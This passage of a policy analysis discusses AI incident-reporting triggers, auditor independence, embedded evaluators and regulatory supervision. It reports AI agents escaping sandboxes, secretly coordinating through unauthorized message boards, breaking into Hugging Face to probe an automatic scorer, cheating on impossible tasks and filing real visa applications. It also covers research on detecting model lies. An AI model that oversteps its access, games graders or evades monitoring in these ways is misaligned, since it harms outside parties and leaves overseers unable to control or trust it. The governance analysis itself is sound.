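When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the breach had been reportable, the due dates would have been as follows.

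| Deadline | Clock starts when the attack begins (July 11) | Clock starts when OpenAI links the attack to its agents (July 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California) | July 26 | August 4 |
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois, from 2027) | July 14 | July 23 |
| 48 hours (proposed for California) | July 13 | July 22 |

If the deadlines had been counted from the attack, both of the shorter ones would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it favors companies that look less carefully. OpenAI told the public one day after it made the connection, which would have met every deadline in the right-hand column. A developer that took three months to make the same connection would also meet them if it then reported promptly.

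California's statute doesn't define "discovering". Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents as early as May, and a regulator might ask whether that was enough to start the reporting period. Legislators could settle this by starting the period when employees have reason to believe an incident may have occurred. They could also require developers to monitor their agents, since otherwise a company can postpone discovery indefinitely by not checking its logs.

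Without a clear duty to report, the public can wait months to learn of an incident. OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, but the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in early September. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar delay at Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and Anthropic disclosed this in October.

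Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself told the government about the applications and that the department processed none of them. But an outsider can't tell from these dates whether the companies were slow to notice the events or slow to disclose them. A regulator would respond differently to these two failures. It could learn which had occurred if every report gave both the date of the event and the date of discovery, but California's form requires only the date of the event.

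The Hugging Face breach became public within days largely because the victim was a technology company that detected the attack and announced it. A small business might not have noticed the attack. Some developers also say little about how they would handle such events. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded OpenAI's statement that it has formal response plans for AI safety incidents, but found no information on a reporting framework for serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

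### What a better trigger would cover

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of events that are likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. Any event involving deception would have to be reported, but an event would no longer have to involve deception to qualify.

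Requiring developers to report any incident "likely to change what the government understands" would cover near-misses as well as disasters. But whether an incident meets that standard is a matter of opinion, so a developer could dispute it as easily as whether the incident involved deception. A workable reporting trigger needs to depend on facts that an employee can check in a log.

The reporting requirement also needs to cover unreleased models. Bommasani and colleagues' report for Newsom presented incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, and the legislature repeated this idea in its findings, which may be why the law focuses on harm to the public. But the law's definition of an incident doesn't require that the model be on the market, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use, so California could fix much of the problem by changing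 only what triggers a report.

A broader trigger would be less of a burden on developers if the first report were short. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, the developer could send a simple notice and supply the details once it has resolved the incident or when officials ask. European data protection law already works roughly this way. A company has 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data, and it may provide the information in phases.

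For the later report, Arnold and Llerena list questions that California's form leaves out:

- How hard was the sandbox to escape, and what had the researchers told the agents to do?
- Which safeguards had the developer removed compared with the public version?
- How long did it take to detect the breach, stop it and warn the victim?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- When will the developer resume testing, and with what new protections?

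The answers would help officials judge whether the breach came from one badly built test or from a tendency that other models share. The question about earlier events seems especially valuable because OpenAI had noticed irregular activity two months before the breach.

### Testing a sample trigger

Suppose a state required a developer to send a short notice within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one of its models, released or not, had done either of the following without instruction:

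- got past a security control, whether the developer's or someone else's; or
- during training or testing, acted on an outside computer system that it had no permission to use.

The table applies this trigger to five events, along with a phrase OpenAI proposed in August when it asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company described a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor for such conduct, and the table shows what would happen if the state used the phrase to decide what they must report.

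| Event | Current definition | OpenAI's phrase | Sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escapes its sandbox and posts to GitHub, a code-sharing site | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| A model under test files real visa applications | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
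| A test agent requests a blocked web page, gets an error message and moves on | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A customer's agent books a flight for the wrong day | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub episode the day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face breach. Under the sample trigger, a developer would have to send a notice as soon as it had reason to believe its agents had left the sandbox, even if it didn't yet know where they had gone, and no one would have to determine what the agents intended.

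The words "without instruction" exempt actions that a researcher requests in a deliberate test. KQED describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The escape and the message would not be reportable because the researcher asked for them, but reaching the wider internet would be, unless the researcher had also authorized it.

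The sample trigger would catch many small events, such as a coding agent editing a file it was only supposed to read. A state could ask for quarterly totals of these and require individual notices only when a model interferes with its monitoring or reaches an outside system. The trigger also does not cover people who steal a model's weights, so theft would need a separate clause.

### Protecting those who report

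Even when the duty to report is clear, a company may not comply if a report exposes it to punishment. The state laws require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an incident may reveal a violation even though the incident itself isn't one.

Suppose a developer faces a $1 million fine for breaking its framework and another $1 million for failing to report the incident that would reveal this. Preparing a report costs $200,000 in staff time and lost goodwill, and the state has a 20% chance of discovering a concealed incident. The developer would pay $1.2 million if it reports, but expects to pay only $400,000 (20% of $2 million) if it doesn't, so it stays silent. If the state promises not to fine developers for violations they report promptly, reporting costs only $200,000, which is cheaper than staying silent.

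Aviation regulators have used this idea for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA jet descending toward Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then arranged for the space agency, NASA, to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. Reporting to NASA seemed safer because it had no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing their contents. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't apply to crimes or accidents, or to pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five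 years.

These exceptions matter because a developer that could escape every fine by reporting would have less reason to follow its framework. A state could copy the aviation limits by protecting only unintentional violations, and only the first within a certain period. It could also let victims sue, so that a report to the state would not deprive a company like Hugging Face of compensation.

Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual breach might identify the developer even without its name. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could combine and anonymize some of their reports. This could work for routine near-misses, but a regulator investigating a serious breach needs to know whose model was involved.

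California already offers some confidentiality. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing a report with other parts of government. But the law does not guarantee leniency for a developer that reports its own failure.

### The case against a broad duty

A regulator can receive more reports than it can assess. Suppose five developers each run 10 million agent tasks a quarter, and one task in 10,000 meets a broad definition of an incident. The regulator would receive 5,000 reports a quarter. If each takes two hours to assess, it would need about 20 full-time employees to assess them all. If ten of the reports describe something serious and the staff have time to read only a random tenth of the reports, they will find one of the ten on average.

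The usual remedy is triage, in which staff or software sort the reports by urgency before anyone reads them closely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the triage of incident information as a design choice California still has to make. It also argues that the state must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. These two aims conflict unless the state can quickly separate serious reports from trivial ones, which is another reason to prefer a trigger based on simple facts.

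Cost is another objection. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, argued that OpenAI's proposals would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established ones. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

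The objection applies more to expensive requirements, such as constant monitoring of agents during training and engineers to secure the test environment, than to a short notice after a breach, which costs very little. California's current reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, so any expansion would burden small companies unless the legislature exempted them. But a small company that trains a frontier model can lose control of it as easily as a large one, and Kimura himself acknowledged that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

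Reports could also help attackers. A full account of the July breach would describe a software flaw that may exist at other companies, and a government database of such accounts would be a valuable target. The state can reduce this danger by keeping technical details out of the first notice and collecting them only after the developer has repaired the flaw. But other companies that use the same software need a warning before then, so someone has to share part of the information with them.

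These are good reasons to keep reports short and sort them well, but weaker reasons for the law not to cover a case like the Hugging Face breach. That breach was not trivial, and Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described it publicly without apparent harm to their security.

### Whether California has changed the law

California had not widened its reporting duty by late November 2026, although many of those involved said they wanted it to. Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On August 21, OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their security throughout development.

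OpenAI did not support the law until after Newsom signed it, and its request was narrower than what Arnold and Llerena wanted, as the table above suggests. A duty to monitor would still be a meaningful addition, because the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the incident is discovered, which may never happen if nobody is required to look.

The request came too late for that year's legislation. The session ended on August 31, and Newsom had until September 30 to sign the bills the legislature had passed, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains. He signed two bills on AI auditors, and on September 18 he ordered a group of experts to recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

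The state published the recommendations on November 18. They would expand incident reporting and require developers to have tested procedures for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline would not by itself have made the July breach reportable, because the deadline applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

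Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

Congress might act first, and it might take a different approach. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. Because of these limits, it probably would not have covered the breach that occurred just before it was introduced.

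As introduced, a second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a revision on November 19 that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but she had not yet published the text. If the original version passed, California might be unable to widen its definition of a critical safety incident.

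## Appointing auditors and setting what they may examine

Developers write their own incident reports, safety frameworks and summaries of internal risk, and a state can't tell whether these are accurate unless someone with access to the company checks them. An auditor can do this, but an audit can be anything from a few interviews to months of testing. An audit's value depends on who selects and pays the auditor, what standard the auditor applies, what the auditor may see and for how long, and who reads the result.

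### What Illinois will require

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required leading AI companies to undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm, as Mission Local notes, but SB 53 has no such requirement. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification.

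The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.

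The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. An auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a critical finding if the developer later disputed it.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, model reports, misleading statements and summaries of internal risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could apparently find a developer compliant without checking whether it had concealed an incident. National Law Review, however, describes the audit as covering the whole act. A careful auditor would probably look into incidents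 anyway, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to them.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

The ban on payments that depend on the findings removes only the most direct conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire someone else next year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year in profit from one developer, and has a 90% chance of being rehired after a favorable report and a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report then costs the auditor $400,000 in expected profit the next year. If a false favorable report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $5 million in lost business, the expected loss from writing one is only $250,000. The auditor therefore expects to be $150,000 better off writing the false report, even though its fee for the audit is the same either way.

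The best evidence on how to change this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported the readings to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

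- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so no money came directly from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated about a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' own honesty. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest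 amount, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

In the AI auditor example, either random assignment or repeat measurement would have been enough. If the developer doesn't choose the auditor, a critical report doesn't affect the auditor's business the next year. Repeating a fifth of the auditor's work gives a 20% chance of exposing a false report, which raises the expected cost of writing one to $1 million. The Gujarat experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

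The common pool would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois is already set to charge large developers a fee when they file their disclosure statements, and legislators could add the cost of the audit to it. Random assignment would be harder because qualified auditors are few and specialized. A random draw might send a group that studies biological weapons to examine an agent's hacking skills. A state could instead draw at random from the two or three groups qualified for each subject, or choose the auditor itself. Even if only two groups were qualified, neither would lose work by criticizing a developer.

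Repeat measurement works for some AI audits. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model if the developer has kept it available. The team can also reread the same files, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company "substantially complied" with a vaguely worded framework, whereas a smokestack has one correct reading. There are also too few AI developers to reveal a pattern like the one in Gujarat, where researchers had readings from hundreds of plants and could notice that suspiciously many were just under the limit.

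Some AI evaluators avoid the problem of fees by refusing them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has a policy of taking no payment from developers for independent assessments. Someone else must fund the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" An evaluator that refuses fees still needs the developer to grant it access.

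### What standard the auditor applies

In Illinois, the auditor will mostly check a developer against a framework that the developer wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and do not make clear who has the authority to decide. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined the internal tests behind OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but would still have had to decide which reading of the framework was right.

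*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practices, as well as its own policies. They would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, computing hardware and how managers make decisions about safety. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

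Audits differ greatly in depth, so the group proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which the group considers the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The group recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At level 2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. At levels 3 and 4, which the group says are not yet feasible, auditors would take even less on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

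| Choice | Illinois, from 2028 | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer chooses | Accredited auditors, on standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient one |
| Payment | Developer pays, but not according to the findings | Other payment models, to be explored urgently |
| Standard | One section of the act, including the developer's own framework | Company claims and policies, regulations, best practices |
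| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Model internals, training processes, records and staff, depending on the level |
| Timing | Once a year | Periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, automated monitoring |
| Readers | Public and state receive a redacted report | Public receives a summary or redacted report; directors, executives and some regulators receive the full one |

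The Illinois act doesn't use these levels. Its access rule and required assessment of internal controls resemble level 2, but an auditor could probably satisfy the act by reading documents and interviewing managers, without testing a model. Two audits that comply with the act may therefore deserve very different amounts of confidence. The act does require the auditor to describe the methods used and the information reviewed, which will help careful readers tell such audits apart. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, explains that this matters because even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if the report is selective or obscure.

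The difference in timing is probably more important. If an auditor finishes in February and the developer lets its agents change the company's own code in March, the February report stays on the website for most of a year. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, such as which permissions the agents had, and the finding would lapse when a condition no longer held. Someone would have to keep checking the conditions, so the audit would depend on continuous monitoring.

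The proposal's 48 authors include experts from universities and think tanks, but several work for organizations that would gain work if audits became common, such as METR and Apollo Research. Miles Brundage, the lead author and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, which promotes such audits and endorsed the Illinois bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These interests don't make the argument wrong, and the authors themselves warn that auditing could decline into a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they want a nonprofit that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

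### How much access an audit needs

Developers resist giving auditors access to the inside of their models because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Whether an auditor needs that access depends on what the audit is for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit and varied three resources in each:

- **Model access** began with the model's answers alone. The next step added the numerical scores behind the answers, and further steps added the model's hidden layers (its intermediate calculations), one at a time.
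- **Data** meant the number of queries whose answers the auditor could see.
- **Compute** meant the size of the "probe", a small neural network that the researchers trained to do the auditor's job.

They trained the probe 64 times for every combination of the three and tested it on cases it hadn't seen. They could then look for combinations that worked equally well. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and few queries, the developer and the auditor can trade one for the other.

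The simplest audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group of people and its average for another. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data to test it. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was fairly large, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor can calculate this gap from the model's answers, so seeing many answers helps more than seeing how the model produced them.

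Access to more than the model's predictions mattered most when the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The probe had to detect these switches. The researchers measured the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen switched response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries were used. The model's numerical score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Going beyond about 100 queries per model added little.

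In the third audit, the researchers tested whether a probe could tell lies from honest replies in four language models that anyone can download, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, a probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90. One given only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not, on average, make up for the lack of a single layer. With both that layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing.

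These high scores depended on testing the probe on the type of lie it was trained on, in which the researchers instructed the model to deceive. On other types of lies, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one type, where a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often made results on new types of lies slightly worse, probably because the probe learned details specific to the type it was trained on.

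Turning these numbers into legal requirements would be unwise. The models in the first two audits took only five input numbers, and the language models in the third are far weaker than a frontier developer's best. The researchers also knew the right answer in every case, which a real auditor doesn't. They note that another auditing method might do better with the same resources. Most importantly, they tested only what an auditor can learn from a model. Much of an Illinois audit will concern what people in the company did, and an auditor needs logs, meeting records and interviews to find that out.

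Despite these limits, the more general finding that different audits need different resources probably holds. If a law gave every auditor the same access, some would see secrets they didn't need and others would be unable to answer their questions. Illinois's "reasonably necessary" standard avoids this, but it leaves the auditor and the company to argue over what is necessary.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

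The most detailed public example of outside investigators working inside a developer is the inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and working conditions. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August when they pointed out gaps in the data.

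They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These concerned which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the hacking test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out several others:

- whether the breach belonged to a broader pattern
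- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behavior
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far its security had failed
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right repairs.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigators would examine, June 26 to July 13. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's systems after July 13, so the investigators saw only part of the unauthorized activity.

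Within these limits, they found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also corrected the early explanation that the agents were after the answers to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, which drove them to look for ways to cheat.

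The extra days made a large difference. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They then tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This was a good way for outsiders to test whether a company had given them nearly everything relevant, and the investigators couldn't have done it with the first selection alone.

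The investigators also couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also had far too much to read. At an average of 2 million tokens each (many had more), 1,300 transcripts would hold about 2 billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time.

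They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. These agents once missed a large amount of data and once invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but said they couldn't be confident they would have noticed. They also couldn't rule out that some of the agents had altered their own records without leaving a trace.

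OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. For example, the investigators' private report had more than a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be published. The investigators stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report said so. Such a statement is useful because readers at least know that the investigators were free to complain.

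The investigators probably faced a subtler pressure than redaction. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. They had taken no fee, so the admission shows that even an unpaid evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill.

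Six days was long enough to reconstruct what the agents did, but a regulator deciding whether to penalize OpenAI would mainly need answers to questions the investigation left out. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed fuller investigations that would trace misbehavior to its causes in training, and acknowledged that these could take weeks or months.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

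An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. This could solve the problem of time, since the evaluator can follow a training run from start to finish and already knows how the company works if something goes wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on September 12, 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised the evaluators "employee level" access.

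Evaluators responded with their own conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. It said that evaluators should control what they write and should disclose their methods and terms of access, and that developers should not own or govern them, pay them according to their findings, or have other significant business with them. The last condition is stricter than Illinois's, under which a firm that sells a developer other services might still qualify as its auditor if courts read "financial interest" narrowly.

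Anthropic acted first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025, so Accenture's appointment is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business.

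OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
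- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training to find and fix faults. It will publish what it discovers, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

The assessors will have less access than employees do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will have four months, but that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack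 messages, where an evaluator might learn what employees worry about. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right given the terms made public so far, though the program is a first phase and OpenAI could still expand it.

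Access to staff is also a delicate matter at OpenAI because of a dispute over dismissals. In October, the company dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, even evaluators who work in the same building.

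An outside auditor or academic who tests a model through its public interface can publish without permission, but sees only about as much as a customer. In simulations by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor with only a model's final predictions couldn't detect a cheating developer at all. An embedded evaluator sees much more but has more to lose. The two could check each other. For example, an annual auditor chosen by the state could read the embedded team's notes and ask what the team had requested but not received.

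The shortage of qualified people makes embedding harder. To protect their secrets, companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). If five developers each wanted a team and only four organizations were qualified, such a ban would leave one developer without a team. It would also prevent evaluators from comparing companies' practices firsthand. METR has since agreed to work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies don't seem to have applied the ban to whole organizations, although they may still apply it to individuals.

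### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as October 5, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently begun to soften its position.

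Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it seeks only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

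A company's right to redact a report may differ little in practice from a right to approve it. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company that is allowed to redact all non-public information can remove almost any finding. A contract seen by Reuters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies have real secrets to protect, but the way a developer trained a model may also explain the model's dangerous behavior. OpenAI redacted some of this training information about the main model in the Hugging Face report.

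Illinois applies the same limits on redaction to audit reports as to model reports, so a developer may remove only material such as trade secrets and security details. The developer must publish the redacted report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit. These terms serve the public better than a general right to remove anything non-public.

The act is weaker on what the state may read. The developer sends officials the redacted report, and if they ask for the auditor's report, the act gives them access to that "with redactions" too. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but the act gives them no clear right to do so. Giving the state the full report would let an official judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing finding,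 without revealing either to competitors.

The voluntary White House accord of September 29 is one page long and doesn't specify how reviews should work, according to Reuters. Under the text quoted by CNBC, signatories are to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring an evaluator to test its models, without letting anyone check whether it follows its own safety framework.

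Goyal and colleagues mention some bills in Congress that would require audits of frontier developers. If one became law, it might replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's if the state's emergency management agency has designated that rule. The federal rule must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The White House accord could not qualify because it doesn't require anything.

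## Giving the regulator its own powers, staff and access

Mission Local reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach agreed to OpenAI's request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A public official with legal powers could have examined them without OpenAI's agreement. Of the governments discussed so far, only the EU can compel a frontier developer to open a model to inspection. The US federal government and the UK rely on consent, and the American states rely mainly on what developers file.

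### Supervision

Supervision is regulation by officials who can demand information from a company and have discretion to act on it. In a 2025 article for the research organization GovAI, Wills takes the idea from banking. Bank supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, review new products before the bank sells them, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They do this routinely, whereas a prosecutor usually needs to suspect a violation first.

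Discretion is most useful when a company's conduct has become riskier without breaking a rule. In the earlier example of unmeasured drift, a developer's staff went from spending ten minutes reviewing each change by an AI agent to spending thirty seconds. A prosecutor would have no case, because the framework required a review but set no minimum time for it. A supervisor who learned of the review times could ask for an explanation, recommend a minimum, and delay the next model if the developer ignored the advice.

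Wills would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would send regular reports, and supervisors could follow up with questions or sit in on meetings. At first, supervisors would mostly spread good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. This amounts to a licensing system, even if officials rarely refuse anyone, so people who oppose licensing frontier AI will probably oppose it too.

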